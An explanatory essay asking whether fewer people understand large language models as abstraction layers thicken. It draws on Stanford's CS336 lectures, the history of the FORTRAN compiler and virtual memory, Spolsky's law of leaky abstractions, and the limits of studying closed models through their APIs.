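# Whether fewer people understand how large language models work as abstraction layers thicken

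## The claim, and what "understanding a language model" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run such a program repeatedly to write their replies, as do the coding agents many programmers now use. Researchers who studied language models once commonly built their own, but many now send text to a model that a company hosts and study its output. Some people who teach the subject believe the field is losing its knowledge of how the models work. They blame abstraction layers, the parts of a system that let people use its lower levels without knowing how they work.

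The opening lecture of CS336, Stanford's course *Language Modeling from Scratch*, includes an unusually plain version of the claim. Percy Liang, one of the course's two main lecturers, gave the lecture on 1 April 2025, according to Stanford's archived course page (2025). A student's blog post, *Language Modeling from Scratch 01* (2025), reproduces its statement of the problem: "researchers are becoming disconnected from the underlying technology." According to the lecture, researchers eight years earlier would implement and train their own models. Six years earlier, they would download a model such as Google's BERT and fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples of the task at hand). "Today, researchers just prompt a proprietary model." The student, writing in Chinese, adds that this fairly describes their own habit of changing the prompt first when something goes wrong.

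After the course ended, Liang repeated the point in a post on X, quoted in *stanford cs336 spring 2025*, that researchers "are becoming detached from the technical details of how LMs work". Timm (2026), who worked through all the assignments open to outsiders, describes the course's premise as a trade-off in the review *If you wish to make an LLM from scratch*. Moving up the levels of abstraction lets people work faster, but makes some kinds of deeper understanding "increasingly easy to never learn". The course does not hold that prompting is a mistake.

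According to the course, the trade can do harm because the layers leak. Details that a layer hides still affect the people who use it, who must then know about them. *CS336 Lecture 1: Language Modeling as Engineering*, one set of notes on the lecture, describes high-level interfaces as hiding "leaky, still-evolving abstractions". Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch*, a machine-written summary, records the same argument in the spring 2026 lecture. Researchers who want to redesign a model's data, architecture and hardware code together also have to take the layers apart, which they can't do by working only at the top layer.

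This is a teacher's observation, unsupported by counts, and a teacher introducing a demanding course has reason to state the need for it strongly. It is also about researchers, not the far larger group of developers who build products on language models. Most of those developers have never trained a model, so they had no such knowledge to lose.

### One prompt, followed down to the chip

Suppose a person types "The cat sat on the" into a chat product. (*Lecture 10*, a set of MIT slides by Farias and Ramakrishnan (2024), follows the same words through a model to the next word, "mat".) The product is a program wrapped around a model, and *Language Models: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2023) distinguishes the two because people readily credit the model with what the product does. The product usually puts hidden instructions from the company before the person's words, setting out the assistant's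 tone, its limits and perhaps today's date. It also adds the earlier conversation. An agent adds descriptions of tools, such as a web search or a code editor, then runs the model, carries out any tool request that comes back, and runs the model again with the result. The model may therefore receive several thousand words when the person typed only five.

The product sends all this through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a hosted model and get text back. Developers can also use the API directly and write their own instructions. With a closed model, such as GPT-4, the API is the lowest layer they can reach, because the owner withholds the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though its makers may withhold the training data and code. A fully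 open model comes with weights, data, training code and usually some checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. People use these labels loosely. *Language Modeling from Scratch Overview and Tokenization* (2025), another set of notes on Liang's lecture, labels Meta and DeepSeek "open source" with "full transparency", although neither company had published the training data of its main models.

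On the server, a tokenizer cuts the text into numbered fragments called tokens. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as its designer wants. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. Yang (2025), in *LLML CS336 Lecture 1 Overview and Tokenization*, ran sentences through OpenAI's tokenizer. The lower-case phrase "international computational" became two tokens, the given name Xiyuan became three, and a 24-character line of Chinese became 35, many of them pieces of a character.

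The details this layer hides still affect users in practice. The Prompt Engineering Guide, a reference site for people who write prompts, describes prompts that perform poorly because the tokenizer splits an acronym or term badly, and calls this a common problem that many developers and researchers overlook. To someone using a chat window, the failure looks like the model is stupid.

Next comes the network. The software looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the first GPT, from 2018, there were 12 layers and each vector held 768 numbers, according to Stanford's lecture slides on prompting; the whole model had 117 million weights. Each layer has two parts. The attention part multiplies every token's vector by blocks of weights to get a query, a key and a value, and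 then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a key. In words, it scores each query against the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. This is how the vector for the last "the" comes to carry information about a cat and about sitting. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. Because attention compares tokens in pairs, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. A developer who has never heard of attention still meets the fact in the limits on prompt length and in the cost of long prompts.

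From the last vector the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that many APIs let the developer choose. If the scores are 4 for "mat", 3 for "floor" and 2 for "sofa" (invented numbers, ignoring every other token), the probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the probability of "mat" rises to 87%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Kim's *Building an LLM from Scratch* (2026) names token boundaries, context limits and sampling settings such as temperature as the places where a hosted model's internals are visible through its API.

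The network runs on several layers of software and hardware. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and Kaashoek, in *Systems Meets AI*, a Princeton lecture, sums up the field as "big data + matrix multiplication + parallelism". A researcher writes one multiplication as a single line of Python using PyTorch, a software framework. According to Tenstorrent's *Module 6*, a chip maker's tutorial, the Python interpreter passes that line to PyTorch's C++ code, which calls a kernel, a small program for the GPU (the type of chip that does most of this work), and the kernel runs as machine instructions on silicon. PyTorch handles most of this for researchers. The introduction to Horace He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* says one PyTorch feature made a model two to four times faster with one added line of code.

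People who train their own models also rely on abstraction layers, as did the researchers of 2017. Building a model "from scratch" always means starting from some existing layer. Students in CS336, for example, may not use PyTorch's ready-made transformer or even its ready-made linear layer, but they may still use PyTorch.

Programmers sometimes remove abstraction layers. In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) describe writing megakernels, single GPU programs that do the work of many smaller ones. In 2025 they could not hold the complexity in their heads, so they built an abstraction layer, and still spent a couple of months on bugs. In 2026 they deleted the layer and wrote the low-level code directly with the help of AI agents. This is a counterexample to the idea that software only accumulates, but a weaker one to the idea that knowledge is declining, because an agent that writes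 GPU code for someone who can't keep it all in mind is doing an abstraction layer's job.

### Where the weights come from

The weights, which the description above takes as given, begin as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that comes next. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.85, the penalty is 0.16; if it gave 0.05, the penalty is 3.0. An optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens for the largest models.

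The result continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Two further training stages change that, and Calvin University's *CS 376 Review, Part 1* distinguishes them by what each teaches. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, which teaches it the format of following instructions. Training on preferences or rewards then teaches it which of several good responses to favour, using human rankings or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

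Few people know all of this equally well, even among those who develop language models for a living. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel sorts developers by where they look for improvement, such as cleaner pre-training data, the later stages of training, or the engineering that makes larger runs possible. A specialist in one camp may know little more about another camp's work than an attentive outsider does.

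### Three kinds of knowledge

A person can understand how language models work in at least three ways. Construction knowledge is knowing how to build and train a model at some scale. Mechanistic knowledge is knowing which computations inside a trained model produce its outputs. Behavioural knowledge is knowing how a model responds to different inputs, without looking inside it.

Stanford's CS336 teaches construction. Its course page for spring 2026 compares it to the classes in which students write a whole operating system, and its assignments run from the tokenizer through GPU code and web data to reinforcement learning. The lecture divides what a builder knows into mechanics (how the parts work), mindset (taking efficiency and scale seriously) and intuitions (which choices of data and design give good results). As Yang records it, the course can teach mechanics and mindset, but intuitions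 only in part, because they don't necessarily carry over from small models to large ones. For example, Summify reports that the feed-forward parts take about 44% of the computation in a small model and 80% in one with 175 billion weights, so speeding up attention helps much less in the large one. The "some scale" in the definition therefore matters, because a person who has trained a model with 100 million weights has real construction knowledge but may still guess wrong about what a frontier laboratory should do.

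Construction knowledge can exist without much mechanistic knowledge. *CS336 Lecture 1 - Overview and Tokenization*, a summary of the 2025 lecture, reports that builders often adopt a design because it tests well, without a full theoretical explanation. Liang's example was SwiGLU, a formula that many current models use in their feed-forward part.

Knowing how a model is built can even suggest the wrong answer about what goes on inside it. Calvin University's course notes on whether language models plan ahead cite research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". A reasonable person who knew that a language model produces one token at a time might conclude that it can't. Nobody could have learned about this planning from the training code. The finding came from interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's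 behaviour by its internal workings, and someone can do such work on weights from the internet without ever having pre-trained a model.

Behavioural knowledge is the easiest of the three to get without the others. A lawyer who has used one chatbot daily for two years may predict its mistakes on contracts better than the engineers who trained it, since they too have to test a finished model to find out what it does. Such knowledge tends to fail where the abstraction leaks. The lawyer may know that the chatbot miscounts letters but not that it works on tokens, and so be unable to tell which other tasks will go wrong for the same reason.

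Liang's timeline is strongest as a claim about construction knowledge, because people have to learn something about how to build a model to train one, but not to prompt one. The shift from training to prompting has, if anything, increased behavioural knowledge, since people who prompt models all day learn a lot about how the models behave. Researchers in 2017 had so little mechanistic knowledge of language models that it could not have declined much.

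### What "rarer" can mean

Even for a single kind of knowledge, "fewer people understand" can mean that fewer people have it, that a smaller share of those who work with the models have it, or that the typical person knows less. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 people once worked with language models and 10,000 of them (50%) could build one. Later, 10 million people work with them and 100,000 (1%) can build one.

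| Invented figures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People who work with language models | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
| People who can build one | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who can build one | 50% | 1% |

In the example, the number of people who understand has risen tenfold, while their share has fallen by a factor of fifty. The share fell because newcomers arrived who never learned, not because anyone forgot, and this is the possibility Timm's wording points to. Liang's words, "disconnected" and "detached", suggest instead that people are losing an understanding they once had. A field full of newcomers needs to teach them, while one whose experts are losing their skills may run short of teachers.

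Counting the people who could train a small language model unaided at two different dates could settle whether their number is falling. Nobody keeps such a count, so the evidence has to come from proxies such as enrolments and the number of people publishing papers on training models or studying their internals. If those rise steadily, the claim that fewer people understand language models is doubtful, even if the share of people who understand them has fallen.

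The share of people who understand language models depends on the group measured, which could be everyone who has ever used a chatbot, professional developers, or researchers who publish on language. Among all users, the share who can build a model has almost certainly fallen sharply, but this is no more alarming than the fact that few drivers can build an engine. Liang's claim holds only if the share has fallen among researchers. Sorting their papers by the models they use gives some evidence, but a researcher who prompts GPT-4 for one paper may have trained several models for others. A survey or test of researchers would be better evidence, and a stable share among them would count against Liang even if the share among developers fell.

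Depth is the hardest to measure. The best evidence would come from giving the same tasks to comparable people years apart, and the claim would be refuted if the later group did no worse. Without that, one can compare people who entered the field before and after chatbots became common, though the earlier group also has more years of practice. Full knowledge is also hard to define. The 2018 GPT learned from about 7,000 books, while a current model takes several stages of training on many machines, so a person today could know as much as someone in 2018 did and still understand a smaller part of the whole. Some questions can be answered without understanding the lower layers. *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), a scholar's online notebook, treats the three as nested boxes and notes that most of its material on language models "doesn't care about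 the details of how the models work".

Proof that understanding had declined would not show why. Between the BERT years and the prompting years, models also became too big for most researchers to handle, and their owners became secretive. The Stanford slides on prompting note that GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, was too large to fine-tune in 2020. They list the sources of GPT-3's training data, but for GPT-3.5 and later the entry is only "Undisclosed". A researcher may prompt a closed model because the API is convenient, because the hardware for the alternatives costs too much, or because the owner allows no other access. If convenience is the cause, people should stay on the upper layers, and know less as a result, even when good open-weight models are free and small enough to run. If size or secrecy is the cause, their knowledge should recover as computing gets cheaper or owners publish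 more. Comparing people who choose an API with people who don't would not settle the question, since those who already know less may be the ones who choose the API. Better evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned learners to work with or without an API, or from the history of earlier abstraction layers in computing, since a determined programmer could look up whatever most of those layers hid.

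## What happened with compilers, operating systems and other earlier abstractions

Programmers have built abstraction layers on top of computers since the 1950s, and some colleagues have often objected that a machine could not do the hidden work as well as a person who understood it. These cases give some idea of what happens to knowledge of a lower level once most people can work without it, though they can't prove anything about language models. Nobody tested programmers' knowledge at the time, and the evidence is mostly recollection, much of it from people who built the layers and were proud of them.

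### The first FORTRAN compiler

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language, the numbered instructions that a computer's circuits carry out, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. They had to fit program and data into a tiny memory with little help beyond the machine's manual. John Backus calls this work "a black art" in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976). He led the IBM team that set out to replace much of it with a compiler, a program that translates formulas a scientist could read into machine instructions. In his account, many programmers saw themselves as a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people, and some professionals opposed even the use of decimal numbers.

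Backus, whose plans these programmers had scorned, called them a "priesthood", but they had reasons to doubt him. According to Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, earlier "automatic programming" systems made the computer run five or ten times slower, and their promoters had credited some of them with almost human understanding. In a 1978 talk printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, he conceded that the scepticism about his own claims "was not really unreasonable".

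A compiler made economic sense because programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the machine did, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the machine's time. Backus believed that programmers would reject a compiler whose programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so his team treated the design of the language as a minor matter and concentrated on producing fast programs. The team told customers the work would take about six months, but it took until April 1957. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) puts the effort at about 18 person-years.

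The handling of tables of numbers gives an idea of the knowledge that went into the compiler. To fetch the number in row I and column J of a table A, stored column by column with K numbers in each column, a computer can work out (in simplified form)

address of A(I,J) = address of A(1,1) + (I − 1) + K(J − 1)

This requires a multiplication for every fetch. A good programmer replaced the multiplication with an addition, because the address moves by K each time J goes up by one. The compiler had to detect where this shortcut was safe, and it did so for loops written with FORTRAN's DO statement. The IBM 704 had only three index registers, the fast counters that hold such addresses. One section of the compiler wrote code for an imaginary 704 with an unlimited number of them. Another simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, and a third used those estimates to fit the code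 to the three real registers.

When the compiler produced its first translated programs in 1956, the results surprised the team that had written it. They would sometimes suspect an error, study the code and find that it was correct. The compiler had rearranged some code in ways that none of them would have thought of as programmers. But someone on the team could explain each surprise. Robert Nelson or Irving Ziller could work out the indexing, and Peter Sheridan could say how a formula had changed beyond recognition. Sheldon Best, who had written the register section, went back to MIT before anyone had finished debugging it, so David Sayre and Richard Goldberg had to learn how it worked from what he had written. According to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from the 1978 conference, they "studied and studied and diagrammed" the section until they could complete the work.

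IBM gave users a 51-page manual. It also sent each computer installation the "Tome", a complete compiler listing four or five inches thick, so that users who wanted to know how the translation worked could read it.

FORTRAN spread quickly. George Ryckman, who ran computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories, reports in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that after eight months it made up 40% of the load on their 704. Writing a program took between a fifth and a tenth of the effort it took in assembly language. With computer time included, the cost of a typical job fell by a factor of two and a half. In April 1958, a survey of 26 installations found that more than half of them used FORTRAN for most of their problems. According to the 1958 report, FORTRAN also cut the cost per working instruction by a factor of four at one contract programming company that kept careful records.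 Most of these figures come from a builder of FORTRAN and a satisfied customer, but they are consistent.

General Motors' 15 to 20 full-time programmers were a bottleneck. FORTRAN let the company train engineers and scientists to write programs themselves. These newcomers didn't need to know the 704's machine instructions, much as most developers who use language models today have never trained one. The professional programmers kept their knowledge of the machine, at least for a while. They could call hand-written routines from a FORTRAN II program, and Ryckman remembers that it was "great sport" to read the machine code and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". It is unknown how many people still did this ten years later.

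Some knowledge of the lower level remained useful to everyone. The compiler reported a missing parenthesis as a "nonzero level reduction", which made sense only to someone who knew how it analysed formulas. Squaring a number with the exponent written as 2 produced a quick multiplication, while the mathematically equal 2.0 produced a call to a slower general routine. The team also ruled out most formulas that mixed whole numbers with decimals, partly because it thought users should know when the machine had to convert one to the other.

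By the late 1970s, Backus complained that programmers had too much contact with the machine. He wrote that languages like FORTRAN "keep our noses pressed in the dirt" of computing addresses, when programmers should be thinking about the result they wanted.

### Memory that managed itself

Operating systems took over another job that programmers once did by hand. When a program was too large for main memory, part of it stayed on a disk or drum, and the programmer had to divide it into pieces and arrange for each piece to replace another at the right moment. Canisius' *Basic Concepts of Virtual Memory*, a set of course notes, describes how several groups automated this around 1961. Their method, virtual memory, divides a program and its data into blocks called pages. When the program needs a page that is not in main memory (a page fault), the operating system fetches it and moves another page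 out.

People who learned to program on such a machine never acquired the old skill. In the mailing-list discussion *vm vs. memory*, someone who began on the Atlas, a Manchester computer from the early 1960s, recalls that users of its programming language "simply didn't know" that the computer had two kinds of memory. Sceptics argued for years that a good programmer could arrange the pieces better than an automatic system.

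For a time the evidence supported the sceptics. Denning (1968), *Thrashing*, examines a failure that could severely slow even the most powerful computers of the day. If too many programs share main memory, none has all the pages it needs. Each page fault then pushes out a page that some program will soon need, which causes another fault, and the processor sits idle while pages move in and out of main memory. Some people wanted to give up paging. Peter Denning's remedy was to let a program run only when main memory had room for its working set, the pages it had been using recently. A user at a terminal could see only that the computer was slow, so someone had to study the paging layer to find the cause.

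Denning later wrote a history of the dispute, *Before Memory Was Virtual* (1996), in which he said virtual memory had become "so ordinary that few people think much about it". He rightly counted this as a triumph of engineering, and he had contributed to it. As with FORTRAN, most users' ignorance did little visible harm because a small group kept studying the level below and publishing what it found. Both cases are success stories, however. Users would probably have abandoned a layer that nobody could repair, and few people would have written its history.

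### Spolsky's law and a stray space

Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) gave programmers their usual name for the trouble with hidden details. It states that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Its main example is TCP, the software that makes the internet look reliable by resending lost data. TCP cannot hide a cut cable or the slowdown on an overloaded network.

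Another of his examples involves virtual memory. Going through a large table row by row can be much faster or much slower than going column by column. Suppose a table has 1,024 rows of 1,024 numbers, each row fills exactly one page, and main memory has room for 500 of those pages. A program that adds up the numbers row by row loads each page once, causing 1,024 page faults. A program that goes column by column needs a different page for every number. If the operating system always removes the page that has gone unused longest, each page has left memory before the program needs it again, so computing the same sum causes 1,048,576 faults. FORTRAN stores tables by column, so going column by column is faster there, and a FORTRAN programmer could find the storage order in the 1956 manual.

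Language models have a similar leak where text becomes tokens. Many tokenizers store a common word together with the space before it, so the last token of "The cat sat on the mat" is "mat" with a space in front. If a developer asks a model to continue the raw text "The cat sat on the" and accidentally leaves a space at the end, the tokenizer may make that space a separate token. A lone space rarely came before "mat" in the training text, because the tokenizer had nearly always joined the space to the word. The extra space therefore shifts the model's probabilities, sometimes enough to give a different or garbled continuation, although the two prompts look identical on a screen. A developer who doesn't know about tokens may spend hours rewording the prompt when deleting the space would fix it. Chat products usually prevent this particular problem by putting their own markers after the user's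 words.

Spolsky concludes that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". A new programmer can start at the top but will sooner or later meet a leak and have to learn the level underneath, so becoming good at programming gets harder as the tools get better. His law therefore gives only limited support to the view that abstraction makes low-level knowledge disappear. If he is right, thicker layers increase the need for such knowledge, but they also let more people work without it until something goes wrong and they have to depend on someone who has it.

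Other programmers thought he had overstated the law. *Coding Horror's All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that it is "overly dogmatic", since software for very large whole numbers gives the same answers however the chip multiplies. Tsai (2002) argues in *Leaky Abstractions* that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so can't fail. When something goes wrong, either the software doesn't meet the specification or the programmer chose the wrong abstraction for the job. This account is tidier, but it only works when the software has a specification.

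### Whether anyone ever understood the whole system

In 2026 several well-known people in software argued on LinkedIn about building things without knowing how they work. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, summarised their positions in *Nobody knows how the whole system works* on Surfing Complexity. The strategist Simon Wardley considered the practice dangerous. Adam Jacob, a software entrepreneur, answered that AI has changed how people develop software and is too useful to go away. Bruce Perens, a veteran of the open-source movement, thought Wardley's fear had already come true, because many developers misunderstand how modern processors and operating systems behave.

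Hochstein added a story from the MIT engineer Louis Bucciarelli's 1994 book *Designing Engineers*. A sociologist told a conference that Americans were technologically illiterate because fewer than 20% knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether he knew himself. He could picture the diaphragm and the coil, but a telephone call also depends on routing methods, echo suppression, satellites, repair crews and the regulation that lets rival companies share a network. He doubted that anyone knew how their telephone worked. Hochstein agrees, and although he considers the situation an old one, he expects AI to make it worse.

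Wardley replied in the comments that nobody had ever needed to understand the entire chain. An executive who never reads code relies on managers who once wrote it and on senior developers who check the work of junior ones. Someone in the chain therefore understands each part, or could relearn it. He worries about code that a language model writes and no person ever understands, where developers delegate the understanding as well as the work.

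Another commenter, who in 1977 was on a team building an all-digital telephone exchange at the Canadian laboratory BNR, gave an example of Wardley's chain. The programmers tried and failed to capture a century of telephone engineering in a few clean layers. The company lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day they went to his office to ask how one old device would respond to a certain signal from another, and he thought about it or looked in his binders. No one on the team could have explained the whole network, but they could get an answer about each part of it by relying heavily on George and his binders.

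Bucciarelli is right that no one person has had complete understanding for a long time, if anyone ever did. So it is not new that no researcher today understands a language model from the prompt down to the chip. Wardley's test is more useful because a chain of specialists can have a gap in it.

### How far language models resemble earlier layers

Siddhartha Rai, an engineer who builds AI systems, argues that AI is another step towards higher levels of abstraction. In *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* site, he recalls that good programmers once managed memory and tuned loops by hand. Most moved to languages such as Java when computers could do this for them, while some stayed at the lower level because their tasks required it. He expects the same division with AI, and he expects the programmer's work to move towards supplying details the model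 can't infer, such as which records to sort, by what key and for whom.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, apply to companies the software designer Larry Tesler's principle that every system has some complexity that can be moved but not removed. Engineers, data specialists and compliance staff handle the difficult work behind a simple chat window, just as a JavaScript programmer leaves assembly language to others. But they argue that language models separate the people who build them from the people who apply them much more sharply than older machine-learning tools did. Companies that used those older tools, for instance to predict which customers would leave, needed people who knew both the method and the business. The paper offers a framework for managers, with company examples, and does not measure what anyone knows.

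Both arguments are mainly about how people divide up work, and in that respect language models closely resemble earlier layers. The resemblance is weaker in the properties that made it safe for most FORTRAN programmers to ignore machine code. One of these was a specification. The 1956 manual described 32 kinds of statement and gave exact rules for what counted as a valid formula. If the compiler produced a wrong result, the user could show that it was wrong, report it, and receive correction cards. A language model's API documentation covers the format of requests and the settings, but no document specifies which text should follow which prompt. A company can write down how it wants its model to answer, but training the model towards that description doesn't guarantee that it will follow it, and many questions have no single right answer to check against.

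Compilers also give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model usually draws its next token at random according to the probabilities. In the earlier invented example, where "mat", "floor" and "sofa" had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, two runs would choose the same word only 51% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 they would agree 77% of the time. Someone who runs an open-weight model can largely remove this difference by always taking the most probable token or fixing the random numbers, which will usually produce the same text again on the same hardware and software. The user of a closed model has less control, since its owner may change the software or the model itself.

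Even if a language model's output were repeatable, it would lack a compiler's guarantee that meaning is preserved. In the first FORTRAN system, a DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and many scattered instructions in another. Users could ignore this rearranging because the compiler's developers had designed every rearrangement to preserve the program's meaning. A language model may give answers that differ in substance to two prompts that mean the same thing to a reader.

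A 2024 post on the blog inkdroid argues that language models differ in kind from earlier abstractions, mainly because people can't look inside them. The Python interpreter is as opaque to most users as a downloaded model, but people can build it from source code, using a compiler that can itself be built from something simpler, and can debug it at every stage. With a language model, according to the post, the source is missing, rebuilding is extremely expensive, and the logic can't be debugged.

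Part of this is a complaint about secrecy and price, and it doesn't apply to small, fully open models, which people can rebuild cheaply. Secrecy also isn't new, since generations of programmers wrote for commercial operating systems and databases whose source code they weren't allowed to read. The objection about debugging would stand even if every company published everything. A programmer can read a compiler's source code and find the rule that produced a strange instruction, but a language model's training code contains no rules for particular outputs, and its weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

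Wardley's chain still holds for construction knowledge, in that some specialist understands the level below. Engineers who build tokenizers, GPU kernels and training runs understand their own parts about as well as the FORTRAN team did, and others can take over their work as Sayre and Goldberg took over Best's. For mechanistic knowledge, no one is in Sheridan's position. He could explain any strange output because he had written the method that produced it. Interpretability researchers have explained some behaviours, such as Claude's planning several words ahead, but they had to discover them by studying a finished model, as a biologist might study a cell.

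The history of earlier abstractions is somewhat reassuring about knowledge of how to build large language models. Most people who used the earlier layers didn't know how to build them, but a minority did, and that was enough. The history is less reassuring about knowledge of how the models work internally, because the people who created the earlier layers understood them, while nobody yet understands a large language model as well. Prompting may also draw away people who would have helped improve that understanding.

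### Deleting a layer

Programmers have usually had to hide the lower level to cope with complexity. Sul and Ré's megakernel, the GPU program they wrote in 2026 without the abstraction layer they had needed the year before, suggests that experts may not always have to. According to their August 2026 essay, an AI agent does nearly everything for a standard job such as a fast matrix multiplication, provided the prompt specifies which low-level GPU instructions to use and how to share the work among groups of threads. A megakernel needs more than one prompt. Sul and Ré put the ideas they had once built into a carefully designed C++ library into their prompts, in an incomplete and messy form, and the agent filled the gaps.

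They conclude that specialised languages for GPU programming, including their own ThunderKittens, will be retired, probably in 2027 or sooner. They see no fundamental difference between an agent and a compiler. Programmers already accept machine code that the compiler has rearranged in ways no one on the team could identify, because compilers are right more often than people. Rai had expected work at the boundary of hardware and software to stay manual the longest, but the agents did work close to this.

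Their comparison covers one team and two projects. By the second project, the authors had another year's experience with megakernels, much of it from building the layer they later deleted, so better agents may not explain the whole improvement. They describe themselves as "a single, biased sample" who knew the domain deeply, and they needed a good deal of GPU knowledge to write the prompts. Their account is therefore poor evidence that such knowledge has become unnecessary.

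They add the caveat that they would retire a layer only where a way to check the results survives it, and would keep the layer in any field where nobody knows what the check should be. After deleting their own layer, they could still check results against slower reference programs that gave correct answers, limits on acceptable rounding error, and their own sense of what a healthy run looks like in a performance chart. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes a small case that easily meets their condition. A programmer published a software library with no code, only 500 lines of description and 500 lines of tests, and used the description to produce working versions in seven programming languages. The library turns a time into a phrase such as "3 hours ago", and people can readily agree on what that phrase should be.

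Shared code also gets tested by everyone who uses it. One member of the FORTRAN group collected error reports from all over the country and sent the corrections to every installation. Ten teams using ThunderKittens would likewise test the same basic operations and benefit from each other's bug reports. If each team instead had agents write its own megakernel, the problems would differ from team to team, and what one team learned would do little for the rest.

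A program can pass its tests even if nobody knows why it was designed the way it was. Another instalment of Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) quotes the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey on a student team that had been adding features quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She calls this problem cognitive debt. The students lacked knowledge about their own program, which programmers had still needed to understand under every earlier abstraction layer.

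Sul and Ré are least sure about newcomers. Abstractions also pass knowledge on to people who lack it, and they can't say whether an agent that fills the gaps for Sul and Ré would do so for someone who has never heard of the techniques involved. FORTRAN's newcomers had a stable language to learn and, from late 1957, a 64-page primer by Grace Mitchell that introduced it in three stages. Backus thought the primer was an important influence on FORTRAN's growth. A beginner who starts from code that an agent wrote for one chip and one task has no such common language to study. The agent can explain the code on request, but Sul and Ré leave open whether that will be enough.

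## What can and cannot be learned about a model through its interface

Sul and Ré could delete their abstraction layer because they were free to work on what lay beneath it. Someone studying a closed model can't do this, however skilled. In *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) use the title term for offering access to a closed model, usually for a fee. The earliest use they know of is from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

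In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask what scientists can conclude about a model they can access only through its interface. They divide research by its aim into model evaluation (what a model does with a given input), model comparison (how two or more models differ), and model interpretability (why a model behaves as it does, studied through either its outputs or its internal workings). Their conceptual analysis establishes which conclusions a given kind of access can support, but doesn't measure how often researchers draw the wrong ones.

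Suppose a researcher asks a hosted model to multiply 300 pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 47 × 86, and gets 270 right answers. The researcher wants to write that the model can multiply two-digit numbers with about 90% accuracy. Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with closed models, each of which undermines a different part of that claim.

### The versioning problem

The sentence relies on the model's name referring to the same thing next month. With 300 new problems each time, chance would rarely move an unchanged model's score by more than about five percentage points. If the score falls to 60% in the summer, something has changed, but the researcher can't find out what.

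Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. This need not mean that either model got better or worse at arithmetic. On a test made up only of primes, a model that switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime" would fall from 100% to 0%, though it never worked anything out.

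Owners still change models without changing their names. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault that had made both worse at understanding images. The company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A study of how well GPT-6 Sol read charts on 23 September would therefore describe a system nobody can use any more. OpenAI also offers a name, chat-latest, that is meant to refer to different models over time. It introduced the name in May 2026 and had changed the model three times by early October.

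Owners also retire models. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5-legacy, which OpenAI withdrew on 11 May 2023, after which nobody could repeat an experiment run on it in April. To detect changes in a model, they consider storing its answers to a fixed set of prompts and comparing them with later answers. This method is unreliable because users have reported different answers to the same prompt from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove the randomness. Repeating a large test regularly and comparing the scores statistically works better but costs more. Companies could be asked to keep every old version running, but old versions keep safety flaws that newer ones have fixed.

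The versioning problem affects evaluation, comparison and interpretability. An owner could largely solve it by letting users choose an exact version, keeping that version available for a reasonable period and credibly guaranteeing both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no owner that did all this. Open weights solve the problem because a downloaded file doesn't change. Researchers should still keep a copy and record their software and hardware, because these can alter a model's output slightly.

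### The credit assignment problem

Even if the system never changed, the researcher might be wrong to say that *the model* did the multiplying, because the product's hidden instructions, filters and tools also shape its answers. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model did alone. If the hosted product passes 47 × 86 to a calculator, the 90% result depends more on when the model calls the calculator than on whether it can multiply.

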